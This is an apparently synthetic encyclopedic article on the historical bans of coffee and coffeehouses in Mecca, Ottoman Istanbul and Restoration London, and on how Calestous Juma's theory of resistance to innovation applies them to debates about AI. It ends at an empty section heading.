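# Historical coffee bans and their use in arguments about fear of new technology

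## Coffee reaches Mecca and is banned in 1511

Between 1511 and 1676, officials in Mecca, Istanbul and London tried to suppress coffee, or the coffeehouses where people bought it and met to talk, hear news, play games or do business. Writers on innovation now treat these bans as early cases of resistance to new technology, and some draw conclusions from them about artificial intelligence. Coffee can count as a technology here because it depended on new ways of growing, roasting and brewing a plant, and because it brought a new kind of meeting place.

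### From Yemen to Mecca

Coffee seeds had to be roasted and pounded before use, and the writer Caroline Stone suggests in the magazine AramcoWorld that this labor helps explain why coffee shops, which sold the drink ready-made, spread so fast. In a mid-sixteenth-century *Responsum* (a rabbi's written answer to a question of religious law), David Ibn Abi Zimra described the raw seed as hard as stone and inedible until toasted in utensils made for the purpose. Cairo eventually had shops that only roasted and pounded coffee. *Café et cafés dans l'Égypte ottomane (xvie-xviiie siècles)* reproduces a description by a member of the French expedition to Egypt, who watched two or three men take turns dropping heavy pestles into a mortar cut from a granite column. A child kept time by the workers' song and reached in between blows to stir.

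The coffee plant probably came from Ethiopia, and people in Yemen were drinking coffee by the fifteenth century. Much of what historians know about its early days comes from Abd al-Qadir al-Jaziri, a sixteenth-century Cairo scholar who wrote a treatise to prove that coffee was lawful. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Coffee* notes that al-Jaziri credited two men with introducing it. One was al-Dhabhani, a jurist from Aden who died in 1470 and had encountered coffee while exiled in Africa. The other was al-Shadhili, a Sufi (Muslim mystic) shaykh who died in 1418, had lived in Ethiopia and made the drink popular at the port of Mocha. A later author listed the introduction of coffee among al-Shadhili's wondrous deeds, so claims about founders call for some caution. Hattox's *Coffee and Coffeehouses* (1985, reissued in 2014) dates the start of the Yemeni habit to the first half of the fifteenth century.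 The stories agree that Sufis drank coffee at night to stay awake for prayer and for *dhikr*, the repeated remembrance of God.

Sufis brought coffee drinking north from Yemen, and it reached Mecca around 1500. People drank two kinds, one brewed from the beans and one, called *qishr*, from the husks, and early writers sometimes confused them. Much of the dispute in Mecca seems to have been about *qishr*, since the authorities seized husks.

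Ibn Abd al-Ghaffar, writing around 1530, reported that by the early 1500s there were many coffee shops near the Great Mosque in Mecca and near al-Azhar in Cairo. Al-Jaziri later relied heavily on his account. Neither man described the rooms, but Stone infers that they were plain because nobody complained of luxury. The authorities ordered one woman who ran a coffee shop in Mecca to close it, but when she pleaded poverty, they let her carry on provided she wore a veil.

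Before these coffeehouses opened, men of modest means had few places to socialize. They could hardly receive guests at home, since the women of the house then had to withdraw to what might be the only other room. There were no restaurants, and people were expected to show restraint in the mosque. In a coffeehouse, people could sit for hours among acquaintances and strangers, with music and chess. These gatherings drew the attention of officials as much as the coffee itself did.

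### The first dispute, in 1509

Most histories of the Meccan ban rely on al-Jaziri, who wrote decades later and defended coffee. Al-Izz ibn Fahd, a chronicler living in Mecca, recorded events as they happened and approved of the ban. Al-Dandani (2020), in *Kha'ir Beg "the Muhtasib" and His Role in the Prohibition of Coffee in Mecca*, compares the two accounts, which is useful because the writers took opposite sides.

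According to Ibn Fahd, an Egyptian shaykh named Shams al-Din al-Khatib issued a fatwa in May 1509 declaring coffee forbidden. A fatwa is a scholar's opinion on a point of Islamic law, which a ruler may or may not enforce. Other scholars and many townspeople objected. The judges of the four Sunni schools of law met, and Ali ibn Nasir, a scholar and preacher of the Shafi'i school, ruled that the drink was lawful. Many of those present agreed, but al-Khatib and two allies still maintained that coffee was intoxicating, and two witnesses testified that it altered the mind.

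Jan Birdi, who commanded the garrison, then arrested the sellers, seized their husks and burned the husks on the Mas'a, the course that pilgrims walk between the hills of Safa and Marwa. He also banned the sale of coffee. Ibn Fahd remarked that these measures had no effect and that coffee became more conspicuous than before. *The Role of Hijaz Cafes in Serving Pilgrims* (Sharif, 2021) also dates this first clash to 1509. The 1511 ban was therefore a second attempt, and several of the same people took part in it.

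### Kha'ir Beg and the assembly of June 1511

Kha'ir Beg reached Mecca in February 1510 with builders, carpenters and engineers, on the orders of Qansuh al-Ghuri, the Mamluk sultan who ruled Egypt and the Hijaz (western Arabia) from Cairo. The sultan also made him commander of the city's Mamluk troops and its *muhtasib*, the market inspector who policed trade and public morals. He was a violent man. In 1507 he had returned from a campaign against tribes on the pilgrim road with eight hundred severed heads, and as inspector he beat people who were slow to clear rubbish from the Mas'a. In November 1510, when the judge of the Maliki school failed to appear to certify some building work, Kha'ir Beg struck him in the chest in front of the workmen and sent him to jail. Seven months later he asked the same judge for an opinion on coffee.

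On the night before Friday 20 June 1511, Kha'ir Beg came upon soldiers celebrating the Prophet's birthday in the Great Mosque with a vat of coffee. In Ibn Fahd's short version, he beat the mamluk (slave-soldier) in charge, locked him up with his poor companions, and sent for two of the judges that night. Al Majalla's *The world's first coffeehouse was in Mecca* retells a fuller version, in which the drinkers put out their lanterns as he approached. He found them passing round a cup, thought it held an intoxicant, and learned from them that it was a new drink made from the husks of a Yemeni bean.

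Kha'ir Beg's surprise is hard to believe. The official minutes also describe him as ignorant of coffee until then, yet earlier that month a physician in Mecca had brought out a treatise against it, and Ibn Nasir had gone to Kha'ir Beg in person, with books of Hanafi law, to defend it. Ibn Abd al-Ghaffar's objection, which al-Jaziri preserved, was that a market inspector had assistants who reported to him on everything sold to eat and drink, so he could hardly have failed to hear of a drink on sale all over the city.

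The next morning Kha'ir Beg assembled jurists, Sufis and physicians. He complained to them that people gathered over coffee like wine drinkers and that the drink harmed them. According to the minutes, sellers offered it in places where men and women met, listened to tambourines and pipes, and played chess and other games. Sharif quotes a comparison with taverns and a report that customers pawned their belongings there. Kha'ir Beg asked two physicians, the brothers Ahmad and Ali al-Kazaruni, whether coffee was harmful. Someone in the audience who knew a little medicine objected that Ibn Jazla, an eleventh-century medical author, had written that the bean burned off phlegm. The brothers rejected this. Other men then testified that coffee had injured them.

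Al-Jaziri passed on the charge that the witnesses came from the physicians' own country and had been dressed as poor men to pass for coffee drinkers. This charge comes from the losing side, and nobody can now check it. But Ibn Fahd, who welcomed the result, confirms that there was pressure. He wrote that Ibn Nasir and a companion eventually agreed "unwillingly, not by choice." A third opponent was beaten and, when he persisted, released as a madman. A fourth, who appealed to Hanafi books, was whipped by the Maliki judge and then jailed. The Hanafi judge, who was ill, assented from home.

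Kha'ir Beg then sent criers through Mecca to forbid the drink. Popular accounts, such as Popular Science's *4 times drinking coffee was illegal*, usually add that coffee was burned. The only burning in Ibn Fahd's record, as al-Dandani presents it, is Jan Birdi's in 1509, so these accounts probably merge the two episodes. Beatings followed the ban. Ibn Fahd recorded that a group of coffee drinkers received about ten strokes or a little more, but he did not name the person who ordered the beating.

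### Why likeness to wine mattered

The Quran forbids wine, and jurists extended the rule to other intoxicants. Opponents of coffee could therefore justify a ban if they could show that it clouded the mind. They had a precedent in hashish, which a passage in the minutes compares with coffee. Some scholars had at first allowed hashish, but all of them condemned it once they saw its effects. Opponents could also argue that people who sat in a circle, passed a cup and sang were imitating wine drinkers, which was wrong regardless of what they drank.

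Coffee's Arabic name, *qahwa*, made things worse because it was also an old poetic word for wine. Hermes (2026), in *The Coffee Poets of 16th-Century Islam*, explains that some jurists asked how a drink could share a name with an intoxicant and not be one. This argument is weak. Al Majalla cites the early lexicographer al-Farahidi, who explained the word by wine's power to dull the appetite, which a drink can do without making anyone drunk. Still, the association put coffee under suspicion before anyone had discussed its effects.

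Ibn Nasir replied in a treatise that the senses and experience showed coffee neither intoxicated nor harmed mind or body, and that comparing it to hashish was a false analogy. Al-Jaziri accused one of the opposing authors, a preacher in Medina, of taking an entire tract against hashish, changing its target to coffee, and putting his own name on it. Ibn Nasir also challenged the argument based on how people drank coffee by appealing to how people had drunk in the Prophet's company. This argument was riskier and later got him into trouble in Cairo.

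Other defenders cited the verse in which God creates everything on earth for mankind, and inferred that a thing is permitted until someone proves otherwise. They contrasted coffee's wakefulness with the drowsiness from alcohol and drugs (Folger Shakespeare Library, 2021). Some also ran tests. Sharif describes trials in which people drank coffee and examiners then talked with them about religious and worldly matters to see whether their minds had suffered. The examiners found no change. The method was crude by modern standards, with no comparison group that Sharif mentions. But it addressed the legal question more directly than the sworn complaints of 1511, because the jurists needed to know whether a person who had drunk coffee could still reason and converse.

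The tests of whether coffee intoxicated people could not settle the other complaint, that the places where they drank it looked like taverns.

### What the sultan ordered

Kha'ir Beg wanted the sultan's backing. Al-Khatib, who had written the fatwa of 1509, drafted the report for Cairo, and he and the two physicians wrote the accompanying question. The judges in Cairo therefore worked from a description that coffee's opponents had written. Ten of them, from all four schools, endorsed the prohibition, citing intoxication and bodily harm as well as the manner of drinking. Some wanted Ibn Nasir beaten, jailed or barred from preaching, and one called him an unbeliever.

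The reply reached Mecca on 3 December 1511. In the text that Sharif quotes, al-Ghuri says he had heard that people drank coffee like wine, mixed intoxicants into it, and sang and danced over it. He argues that even water from Zamzam, the holy well in the Great Mosque, would be forbidden if people drank it that way, and concludes that coffee's "consumption and its circulation in the markets must be prevented." Al-Dandani's summary of the decree is similar but includes an order to punish anyone who called coffee lawful. Ibn Fahd missed the public reading but heard that the sultan had forbidden the drink and threatened drinkers with exemplary punishment.

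The sultan's decree upheld the ban, so accounts in which the sultan, a coffee drinker himself, reversed it are wrong about the decree. His answer took more than five months, and the same messenger carried a second decree that praised Kha'ir Beg and gave him more building work at Jedda and Yanbu, so Popular Science is also wrong to describe a "swift rebuff."

The claim that al-Ghuri forbade public gatherings and left private drinking alone is easier to defend. Al-Dandani reads the decree as aimed at where and how people drank, and the comparison with Zamzam water supports her, since nobody thought that water was unlawful in itself. Al-Jaziri observed that the sultan never banned coffee in Egypt, his own seat of government. He suggested that al-Ghuri was "blocking the means," a legal principle that lets a ruler forbid a lawful act because it tends to lead to an unlawful one. But this is an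 interpretation of the sultan's reasons, and the order as Sharif quotes it covers consumption as well as sale, with no exception for people who drank at home. The documents best support a general ban in Mecca based largely on a complaint about behavior, and that basis made the ban easy for later drinkers and jurists to get around.

### How the ban lapsed, and what legend added

Al-Dandani's reconstruction of the record includes no order lifting the ban. People kept drinking coffee, including the group that had received ten strokes. Al-Dandani attributes this to coffee already being too common in Mecca and to Meccans not believing it was intoxicating or harmful.

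The ban also lost its patron, Kha'ir Beg. In the spring of 1512 he assaulted the market inspector of Jedda, dragged him by a cloth round the neck, and asked a judge to certify that the man had been drunk. The judge refused without seeing him. The inspector sent his bloodstained clothes to Cairo, and the sultan removed Kha'ir Beg from his command.

He returned to Cairo in March 1513, bought back the sultan's favor with a large payment, and received further commissions. He died on 7 March 1516, and al-Ghuri himself prayed at the funeral. Many retellings wrongly say he was executed for banning coffee. He did fall into disgrace, but because of the assault in Jedda.

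Kha'ir Beg was not the governor of Mecca either, though Hermes and others give him that title. The sharifs ruled the city under the sultan's authority. When Kha'ir Beg announced that Meccans must bring all their lawsuits to him, the sharif Qaytbay demanded to see a decree from the sultan requiring this. That demand would make little sense if Kha'ir Beg had been governor. Calling him governor turns a dispute about law and public morals into a story about a ruler afraid of his subjects. Ancient Origins' *Coffee Sparked a Controversial Caffeine Crackdown in Mecca*, for example, refers to fears of protest "against his rule."

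The satirical verses that supposedly provoked him belong to the same version of events. Al-Dandani's detailed account, which draws on the chronicle and the minutes, doesn't mention them. Poets did write about coffee in those years, and one wrote fifty lines partly about whether it was lawful, but that is different from mocking an official. Fear of political talk in coffeehouses is well documented for other cities in later years, but the complaints recorded in Mecca in 1511 concern intoxication, health, music, games and mixed company.

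Ancient Origins also gives 1524 as the year the fatwa was lifted, and other writers credit this to the Ottoman sultan Selim I. Selim died in 1520, so the sultan in 1524 was his successor, Süleyman. The Mamluk state, whose sultan had issued the decree, had fallen to the Ottomans in 1517. Coffee did not become legal at any single moment. Ibn Fahd's son Jarallah, who continued his father's chronicle, recorded occasional further fatwas against coffee, and Istanbul issued several orders against coffee and coffeehouses during the sixteenth century. By the end of the century, according to Sharif, the argument in the Hijaz was practically over, and coffeehouses there were giving pilgrims food and shelter.

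## The Ottoman and English attempts to close coffeehouses

Istanbul had coffeehouses by 1554 or 1555, according to the historian Ibrahim Pechevi (d. 1649). He described educated men reading there, talking about poetry and playing chess and backgammon. He also listed customers the pious thought should have been elsewhere, including judges, officials waiting for a post, imams and muezzins. Some religious scholars said it would be better to go to a tavern. They complained mainly that people were going to coffeehouses instead of mosques.

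In *17. Yüzyılda Mühimme Defterleri ve Ayntâb/Antep Şer‘iye Sicilleri Örneklerinde Kahvehânelerin Kapatılması*, Karagöz (2020) traced the dispute through the registers in which the sultan's council copied its outgoing orders. She found no general ban on drinking coffee. The Ottoman state closed coffeehouses because it objected to what people did in them.

### Orders and fatwas before Murad IV

In the earliest order that Karagöz cites, dated 9 September 1559, the council told the judge of Homs in Syria to clear coffeehouses out of some shops near a mosque. The council sent similar orders to Jerusalem, Aleppo, Damascus and Istanbul during the 1560s. A local judge had often written to the capital first, so the council was partly responding to complaints. The judge of Aleppo reported in 1565 that music and misconduct went on in the coffeehouses day and night, despite an earlier ban. The council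 called such places gatherings of sinners, a phrase it also used for taverns.

Ebussuud, the empire's chief mufti until his death in 1574, issued several fatwas on coffee. When asked whether a man might drink it to help him study or digest, he replied by asking whether anyone would use a thing that sinners drank amid their debauchery. He classed coffee as *mekruh* (disapproved of) rather than *haram* (forbidden). He was harsher on people who defied the sultan's repeated bans by keeping coffeehouses where customers took opium, played games and missed their prayers. He prescribed severe punishment and long imprisonment for these coffeehouse keepers, and wanted officials dismissed if they let them off. A later writer, Akhisari, credited him with a ruling that coffee itself was forbidden, but the published collection of Ebussuud's fatwas that Karagöz used doesn't contain it.

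Bostanzade Mehmed, a later chief mufti, defended coffee in a verse fatwa in 1592, eighteen years after Ebussuud's death. He dismissed the doubts about it as empty and hypocritical, and recommended the drink for clearing phlegm and preventing nausea. He disagreed with Ebussuud about the drink but did not address Ebussuud's severest ruling, which concerned the company in which people drank it. The Ottoman government more or less sided with Bostanzade on coffee and with Ebussuud on coffeehouses.

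By Bostanzade's time, enforcement had weakened. Pechevi wrote that the bans failed under Murad III, who ruled from 1574 to 1595, because the trade was too profitable. Even religious scholars opened coffeehouses or rented them. Muftis had once argued that roasting turned the beans to charcoal, which was unlawful to consume, but they now decided that it did not. According to Bar Vademecum, a blog that summarizes the chroniclers, grand viziers invested in large coffeehouses and rented them out for one or two gold pieces a day. Loyola University Chicago's *Catalogue Entry* on a festival procession describes coffee sellers performing a comic sketch of coffeehouse life for Murad III, who enjoyed it and agreed to leave the coffeehouses alone for a time.

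### Murad IV and the fire of 1633

Murad IV came to the throne as a boy in 1623, a year after soldiers killed his brother, Osman II. According to Ekinci, soldiers in Istanbul revolted when Murad punished the killers, and he made concessions until he could have them swear loyalty in public. He had gained control by the end of 1632. After these revolts, he had good reason to dislike coffeehouses, where soldiers and townsmen talked about the government.

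The next year a fire started in the Cibali district, on the Golden Horn. Ekinci blames a man who fell asleep while smoking a pipe in a boat, and puts the loss at more than 20,000 homes. EBSCO's *Great Fire of Constantinople* estimates that a fifth of the city burned. The date is uncertain. The court historian Naima (d. 1716) placed the fire in August, and Karagöz dates the order closing the coffeehouses to 2 September, about a month later. EBSCO gives 2 September for the fire, so someone has probably confused the two dates.

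Some people blamed smokers in coffeehouses for the fire. The chief mufti, Ahizade Hüseyin, ruled that coffee and tobacco were both harmful innovations. The chronicler Solakzade (d. 1658) suggested that the mufti did so out of fear, to suit the sultan.

The order of 2 September went to the judge and police chief of Eyüp, just outside the city walls. Officials there and in nearby districts closed 120 coffee shops, pulled down their hearths, and listed each shop's operator and location. Karagöz considers Murad's ban distinctive for this thoroughness, since earlier orders had mostly dealt with places that someone had complained about. The government also sent an officer to Bursa to demolish the coffeehouses there. Farther away the ban had less effect, and both Naima and the traveler Evliya Chelebi noted that coffeehouses outside Istanbul could stay open. Even in the capital, court registers still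 described some premises as coffeehouses.

### Coffee, tobacco and the death penalty

The evidence suggests that Murad executed people for smoking tobacco, not for drinking coffee as many popular accounts claim. The council had already banned growing, selling and smoking tobacco by 1618, when it complained that smokers neglected their work and that the price of wax had gone up. In a September 1631 order, it added that smoking caused fires, and it threatened judges who failed to act. Naima reported that smokers faced death under Murad. ANAMED, a research center in Istanbul, describes smoking as a capital offense in the 1630s and notes that the authorities punished it much more severely than other forms of intoxication.

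Naima also recorded a justification by the preacher Kadizade Mehmed, whose sermons against religious innovation had brought him to the palace. Kadizade conceded that nobody had established that tobacco was unlawful in itself, but argued that because the sultan had forbidden it, anyone who went on smoking was defying him and deserved to die. Karagöz warns that this passage may be hearsay, because it survives in Naima's history and not in a collection of Kadizade's own rulings. But it fits the order of 1631, which quotes the Quranic verse on obeying those in authority.

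Merchants could still trade in coffee and people could drink it at home, whereas tobacco was illegal even indoors. In December 1639 officers searched the house of a non-Muslim named Yani, found tobacco and took him into custody. The court record ends with his arrest. Karagöz cites no case of anyone executed for drinking coffee. A man who kept his coffeehouse open could perhaps have faced the same charge of disobedience, and many people smoked and drank coffee in the same room. This may be why later writers merged the two offenses.

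The gatherings explain the closures better than they explain the deaths. Naima approved of shutting the coffeehouses because conversation in them turned into gossip and slander against the state. ANAMED notes that many people at the time suspected that the tobacco bans, too, were meant to discipline an unruly city, although the official reason was fire. Naima was a court historian writing decades later, and he distrusted the soldiers of his own day, so his praise for Murad's severity deserves some skepticism. But his account of the motive matches the orders, which repeatedly mention sedition and disorder.

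### The sultan in disguise and the leather sacks

A 2023 teaching handout from the University of Arizona says that Murad entered a coffeehouse in disguise one night in 1633, heard customers criticize his government, and banned coffee soon afterwards. It adds that anyone caught drinking coffee twice was thrown into the Bosporus in a leather bag. Wikipedia's *Murad IV* says that the sultan "reportedly" threw off his disguise and beheaded offenders himself.

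Hürriyet Daily News' *Coffee and coffeehouses among the Ottomans* quotes Antoine Galland, a French scholar of the late seventeenth century, who told the disguise story about a grand vizier instead of Murad. Galland's vizier hears "grave people discoursing seriously on the affairs of the empire, blaming the ministry." In the handout, Murad hears "persons soberly discoursing on the affairs of the empire, blaming the administration." These are surely versions of the same sentence, which a writer at some point moved from one man to the other.

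Galland's version isn't firm evidence either. He got the story from someone else and didn't name the vizier. Readers usually assume the vizier was Köprülü Mehmed, but Galland set the scene before the war over Candia in Crete, and Köprülü took office in 1656, years after that war began. In Galland's account, the vizier also visits the taverns, finds soldiers singing and talking about love affairs and battles, and leaves the taverns open.

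The drownings in sacks have also been attributed to more than one man. In a book extract on the website of the coffee seller Sweet Maria's (2020), the old vizier first has coffee drinkers beaten and later has coffeehouse owners and their more conspicuous customers sewn into leather sacks and drowned. None of the orders or chronicles that Karagöz quotes describes such drownings under either man, so the story is best treated as legend.

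### How the Ottoman closure ended

Enforcement gradually weakened after Murad died in 1640. According to Macmillan's *Listening to the Past*, Katib Chelebi lived through the ban and worked for much of his life as an army accountant. He wrote that after Murad's death the authorities sometimes forbade tobacco and sometimes allowed it, until the chief mufti Bahai Mehmed, who took office in 1649, declared it lawful. Mehmed IV, who became sultan in 1648, approved the reopening of coffeehouses in his first years. The closure in Istanbul therefore officially lasted fifteen years or a little more, though it was probably shorter in practice.

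The council continued to issue orders against particular coffeehouses, including those in Manisa in 1657 and one in a village near Bursa in 1664. In a 1665 order about the town of İzmit, it described coffeehouses as abolished throughout the empire. Yet in October 1664 the government had approved a lease for a woman in İzmir whose property included a coffeehouse, a coffee oven and a mortar. Karagöz allows that the word for "coffeehouse" here may mean a shop that only sold ground coffee. Even so, officials were plainly deciding case by case.

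### Why Charles II feared coffeehouse news

England's first coffeehouse opened in Oxford in 1650, and London had one by 1652. The best-known English attack on the drink itself is *The Women's Petition against Coffee* (1674), an anonymous pamphlet in which wives complain that coffee has made their husbands impotent. Its bawdy humor, and the equally bawdy men's reply, suggest that it was satire rather than a real petition.

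Charles II worried about public access to news. Cowan (2004) notes in *The Rise of the Coffeehouse Reconsidered* that before the monarchy returned in 1660, the marquis of Newcastle had advised Charles to forbid the public any news, so that people would talk about hunting and hawking. The crown gave its secretaries of state a monopoly on printed news, but it could not easily control the handwritten newsletters that people read in coffeehouses. One coffeehouse keeper in Bread Street met regularly with a clerk of the House of Commons to copy its proceedings illegally, and copies went on sale in his coffeehouse.

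In late 1666 Charles II discussed closing the coffeehouses with his chancellor, the earl of Clarendon. Clarendon complained that people thought coffeehouses had "a charter of privilege to speak what they would," and proposed banning them and using spies. Another minister, William Coventry, objected that the excise duty on coffee was valuable and that a ban would cause resentment. He added that the king's friends spoke more freely in coffeehouses than they dared to anywhere else. Charles dropped the idea.

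Charles II returned to the idea of banning coffeehouses in 1671, and in 1672 he asked a group of judges whether a ban would be legal. They apparently discouraged him, because he settled for a royal proclamation against spreading false news. A royal proclamation was an order the crown issued without Parliament, and its legal force was open to dispute. He issued another in May 1674. Neither proclamation did much to stop the talk.

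In November 1675, after Charles had suspended Parliament, critics attached libels to the king's statue at Charing Cross. A pamphlet accusing the court of plotting to introduce popery and absolute rule then appeared in the coffeehouses. The House of Lords ordered it burned, and booksellers more than doubled its price. High-church royalists dominated the court at that point, and this time the privy council backed a ban.

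### The proclamation of 29 December 1675

In *A Proclamation for the Suppression of Coffee-Houses*, Charles gave two main reasons for closing them. Tradesmen were wasting time there that they might have spent at work, and the "Idle and disaffected persons" who met there invented and spread "False, malicious and Scandalous Reports" that defamed the government and disturbed the peace. He did not claim that coffee harmed anyone.

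From 10 January 1676, nobody was to keep a public coffeehouse or sell coffee, chocolate, sherbet or tea for drinking on the premises. Magistrates were to recall all licenses at their next sessions and grant no more. Anyone who kept selling would be fined £5 a month under a 1663 statute, and persistent offenders would face the most severe punishments the law allowed. People could still buy coffee to drink at home, much as they could in Murad's Istanbul.

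The licenses were the ban's legal weak point. Under the 1663 statute, sellers of these drinks had to get a license from local magistrates, who were supposed to check that they had paid their excise duty. A licensed keeper could argue that the king had no power to cancel what Parliament had authorized. In 1672, 140 keepers had already made a similar case in a petition to the lord treasurer, complaining that the crown's agents harassed them despite their licenses. Ellis, in the commentary *A Proclamation for the Suppression of Coffee-Houses*, calls the proclamation's wording confident but its legal mechanism not robust.

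### The protest and the proclamation of 8 January

On 1 January a newsletter writer described London as "in a mutinous condition" over the coffeehouses. Ralph Verney, from a well-connected family, predicted that people would keep meeting over untaxed sage or rosemary drinks, so only the crown would lose.

The coffeehouse keepers went to Whitehall on 6 January. They told the king that they had bought stock, signed leases and taken on servants and apprentices, and that the ban would ruin them. They did not argue for free discussion of politics, which hardly anyone in England would then defend if it meant false news or sedition.

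The next day the council took up the legal question. In Middlesex the licenses had run out, and the judges agreed that magistrates could be asked not to renew them. Many licenses in the City of London were still valid, and the judges could not agree on what to do about those. To get round this, the lord chief baron, a senior judge, focused on the gatherings rather than the drink. He argued that keepers might lawfully sell coffee "as the shops do," for people to take away, but that forty or fifty people sitting in a room drinking it might be a nuisance, and magistrates could refuse a license on that ground.

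On 8 January Charles issued another proclamation, which let the keepers go on selling until 24 June if they swore the oaths of allegiance and supremacy and entered into a bond of £500, a hundred times the monthly forfeit of £5. Each keeper promised to do his utmost to keep scandalous papers, books and libels out of his house, and to stop customers spreading false or scandalous reports about the government or its ministers. He had to report any such material or talk to a secretary of state or a justice of the peace within two days. Ralph's relative Edmund Verney thought it better to close the coffeehouses than to make their keepers betray their guests.

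The London Gazette printed these terms directly below *A Proclamation for the better Discovery of Seditious Libellers*, in which the king promised £20 for exposing a secret press and £50 for identifying the author of a libel.

### Was the English ban withdrawn after ten days?

Charles postponed his ban on coffeehouses ten days after proclaiming it, though he is usually said to have withdrawn it. The second proclamation came on 8 January, two days before the ban was due to start, so the coffeehouses never had to close, but it still set an end date for the trade. Marshall (2016), in *London Coffe Houses*, dates the first proclamation to 23 December, which would make the interval sixteen days, but the printed text is dated 29 December.

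According to Cowan, the dispute continued past January. Within days of the reprieve, officials arrested several people on suspicion of spreading seditious news. The June deadline passed without a closure, and on 21 July the king granted six more months. In October, news of a planned naval expedition against the pirates of Algiers leaked to the coffeehouses. The government canceled the expedition, fearing that the pirates had spies among the customers, and the king and council summoned several keepers for questioning. Charles still accepted another petition in January 1677 and let the trade continue, but warned that he might change his mind if keepers broke their promises. The privy council discussed a complete ban again in December 1679, but backed down after the keepers lobbied again.

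Charles's brother, James II, made the last attempt to control coffeehouses by direct royal order. In October 1688, weeks before he lost the throne, he issued proclamations against coffeehouses that carried any newspaper except the official London Gazette. Later governments still objected to seditious libel and false news but left the coffeehouses open.

Cowan attributes the failure of Charles's ban more to the coffeehouses' licenses than to the victory of English liberty over a despotic king described in older histories. Much of Charles's own government licensed, taxed and used the businesses he was trying to close. Magistrates had issued the licenses under an act of Parliament, parish and ward bodies met in coffeehouses, and by 1685 duties on coffee and similar drinks made up more than 4 percent of the crown's net excise revenue.

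## How Juma and Pessimists Archive use the bans

Profits from coffee helped defeat Charles II's ban, but Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar who taught technology policy at Harvard, paid more attention to the people who stood to lose from the new drink. Coffee is the first case in his *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), which covers some six hundred years of resistance to new technology. Juma wanted to know why people resist and what governments should do about it. Pessimists Archive, a project that collects past alarms about new things, tells many of the same stories but is meant to make readers less afraid. In 2023 a prominent investor cited the collection to argue against fears of AI.

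### Perceived loss

Juma came to the subject in the late 1990s, when he was executive secretary of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity and oversaw negotiations about genetically modified crops. Supporters of the crops said that farmers would need less pesticide. Environmental groups opposed the crops even though they had campaigned against pesticides for years. In *Humans once opposed coffee and refrigeration*, a 2016 Washington Post interview, Juma told Overly that the groups that oppose a technology are very often ones that might benefit from it.

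*Innovation and Its Enemies* has nine case studies. The Belfer Center's page for the book lists coffee first, followed by the printing press, margarine, farm mechanization, electricity, mechanical refrigeration, recorded music, transgenic crops and a genetically modified salmon.

Juma explains all of them as responses to perceived loss. In The Conversation's *When people become innovation’s greatest threats*, he said that people oppose technologies because they expect to lose income, identity, worldview or power, not simply because the technologies are new or because people are ignorant. The loss is "perceived" because people act on what they expect to happen, but it can still be real. Juma told Thought Economics that the fear of loss was real and that education would not remove it. Education might even make people better at spotting what they stood to lose.

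Juma thought people resist a new technology more strongly when they think a few will get the benefits while many bear the risks, or when the harm would come at once and the benefits only later. Scientific evidence that doesn't address the loss they fear may then fail to calm them, and can even harden their opposition.

### How well coffee fits the theory

Juma identified three main sources of opposition to new products: people with a commercial interest in an existing product, people who identify with it, and people who would lose power if things changed. In business, "incumbents" ordinarily means the first group, but the word also covers anyone whose power comes from what a new product would displace.

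His coffee chapter has examples of all three. The economist Art Carden, in a 2017 article for the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), summarizes the chapter's account of brewers, vintners and the East India Company advising European governments on how to regulate coffee. Sweden prohibited coffee imports five times between 1756 and 1817, and France made all coffee come in through Marseille to make the trade easier to control and tax. As for identity, Juma told Overly that coffee took much longer to catch on where people already had a favorite drink, such as beer in Germany, wine in France or tea in England. The rulers who feared talk in coffeehouses illustrate the loss of power.

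The bans in Mecca, Istanbul and London fit the theory unevenly. Power explains a good deal about the bans of Murad IV and Charles II, and worldview partly explains the objections of the jurists who thought coffee drinkers were behaving like wine drinkers. Commercial rivalry explains very little. The surviving accounts don't show any of the men behind the Meccan ban selling a competing drink. In London, the strongest commercial interest favored coffee, and tea was hardly the incumbent in 1675, since Charles's ban covered it too. The commercial incumbents Juma describes appear mostly in the later history of coffee in Europe.

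Juma also thought that claims about coffee causing sterility or hysteria came from an instinctive reaction. "People react intuitively, and they collect the evidence to support what they're doing," he told Overly. Kha'ir Beg's assembly in Mecca, with its selected witnesses and reluctant signatures, looks a lot like this. But the argument in the Hijaz also included trials of whether coffee drinkers could still reason and converse, which are hard to describe as a search for evidence to support a gut feeling.

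### The lesson about superior technologies

Coffee succeeded among religious men who needed to stay awake because it worked better than any other stimulant they had. Juma drew what he called the biggest lesson of the coffee story from this success. If a technology is "overwhelmingly superior to its predecessors," he said, "chances are that technology will get adopted no matter what."

This is a prediction about adoption, not a claim that the technology will turn out to be safe or that the people who objected were wrong about its effects. Juma also didn't treat superiority as enough in every case. In *Change's Challengers*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, Alex Trembath describes superiority as a powerful but insufficient condition. According to the Belfer Center's summary, the book explains why resistance "is not always futile." Printing was plainly a better way of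 spreading texts than copying them by hand, yet by Juma's account Muslim cultural traditions delayed its acceptance in the Ottoman Empire for four centuries. Juma quoted the medievalist Lynn White, who thought the fate of an invention depends as much on social conditions and the imagination of leaders as on the invention itself.

The coffee story only loosely supports the "no matter what" claim. Coffee survived its bans, but the next chapter describes a superior technology that was delayed for centuries.

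### What Juma said about AI

Juma spoke about AI in several interviews when the book came out. He told The Conversation that there was general disquiet about AI, gene editing, robotics, drones and 3D printing, mainly because their effects were likely to be "qualitatively different from historical experiences." Large parts of society had had time to adjust in earlier cases, he said, but machines could now learn some tasks faster than society could retrain the workers who did them. He called this largely unprecedented and concluded that "technologies will need to be governed differently."

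In the same interview, Juma said that the dynamics of resistance had hardly changed in six hundred years. He thought that people object to new technologies for the same kinds of reasons as they always did, but also that the technologies had started to change things faster than before. Someone who quotes only the first point can use him to argue that fear of AI is no different from the old fear of coffee, but the second point counts against that argument.

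Juma worried mostly about work and the speed of change. He also mentioned wider concerns, and noted that Bill Gates and the astronomer Martin Rees were urging society to reflect deeply on AI. He thought people should look for a new way of living with the technology instead of opposing it. He thought technologists had usually paid too little attention to social consequences, but he discussed with Overly the "kill button" that Google and others were working on for AI systems as a sign that this might be starting to change. Juma died in December 2017, nearly five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so nobody can say what he would have thought of current systems.

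The claim that fears of new technology are overblown is therefore at most part of what Juma believed. He did say that resistance came from perceptions and "not actual evidence," and he accused some opponents of misinformation and "downright lies." But the book's description calls concerns about morals, health and the environment legitimate, and adds that deeper economic and social worries often lie behind them. Juma also told Thought Economics that he didn't accept that society should always innovate. He proposed what he called inclusive innovation, in which the public shares in both the benefits and the risks of a technology, and companies and governments involve the people it will affect in its design. This proposal suggests that he didn't think the objections were merely foolish.

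### How reviewers read the book

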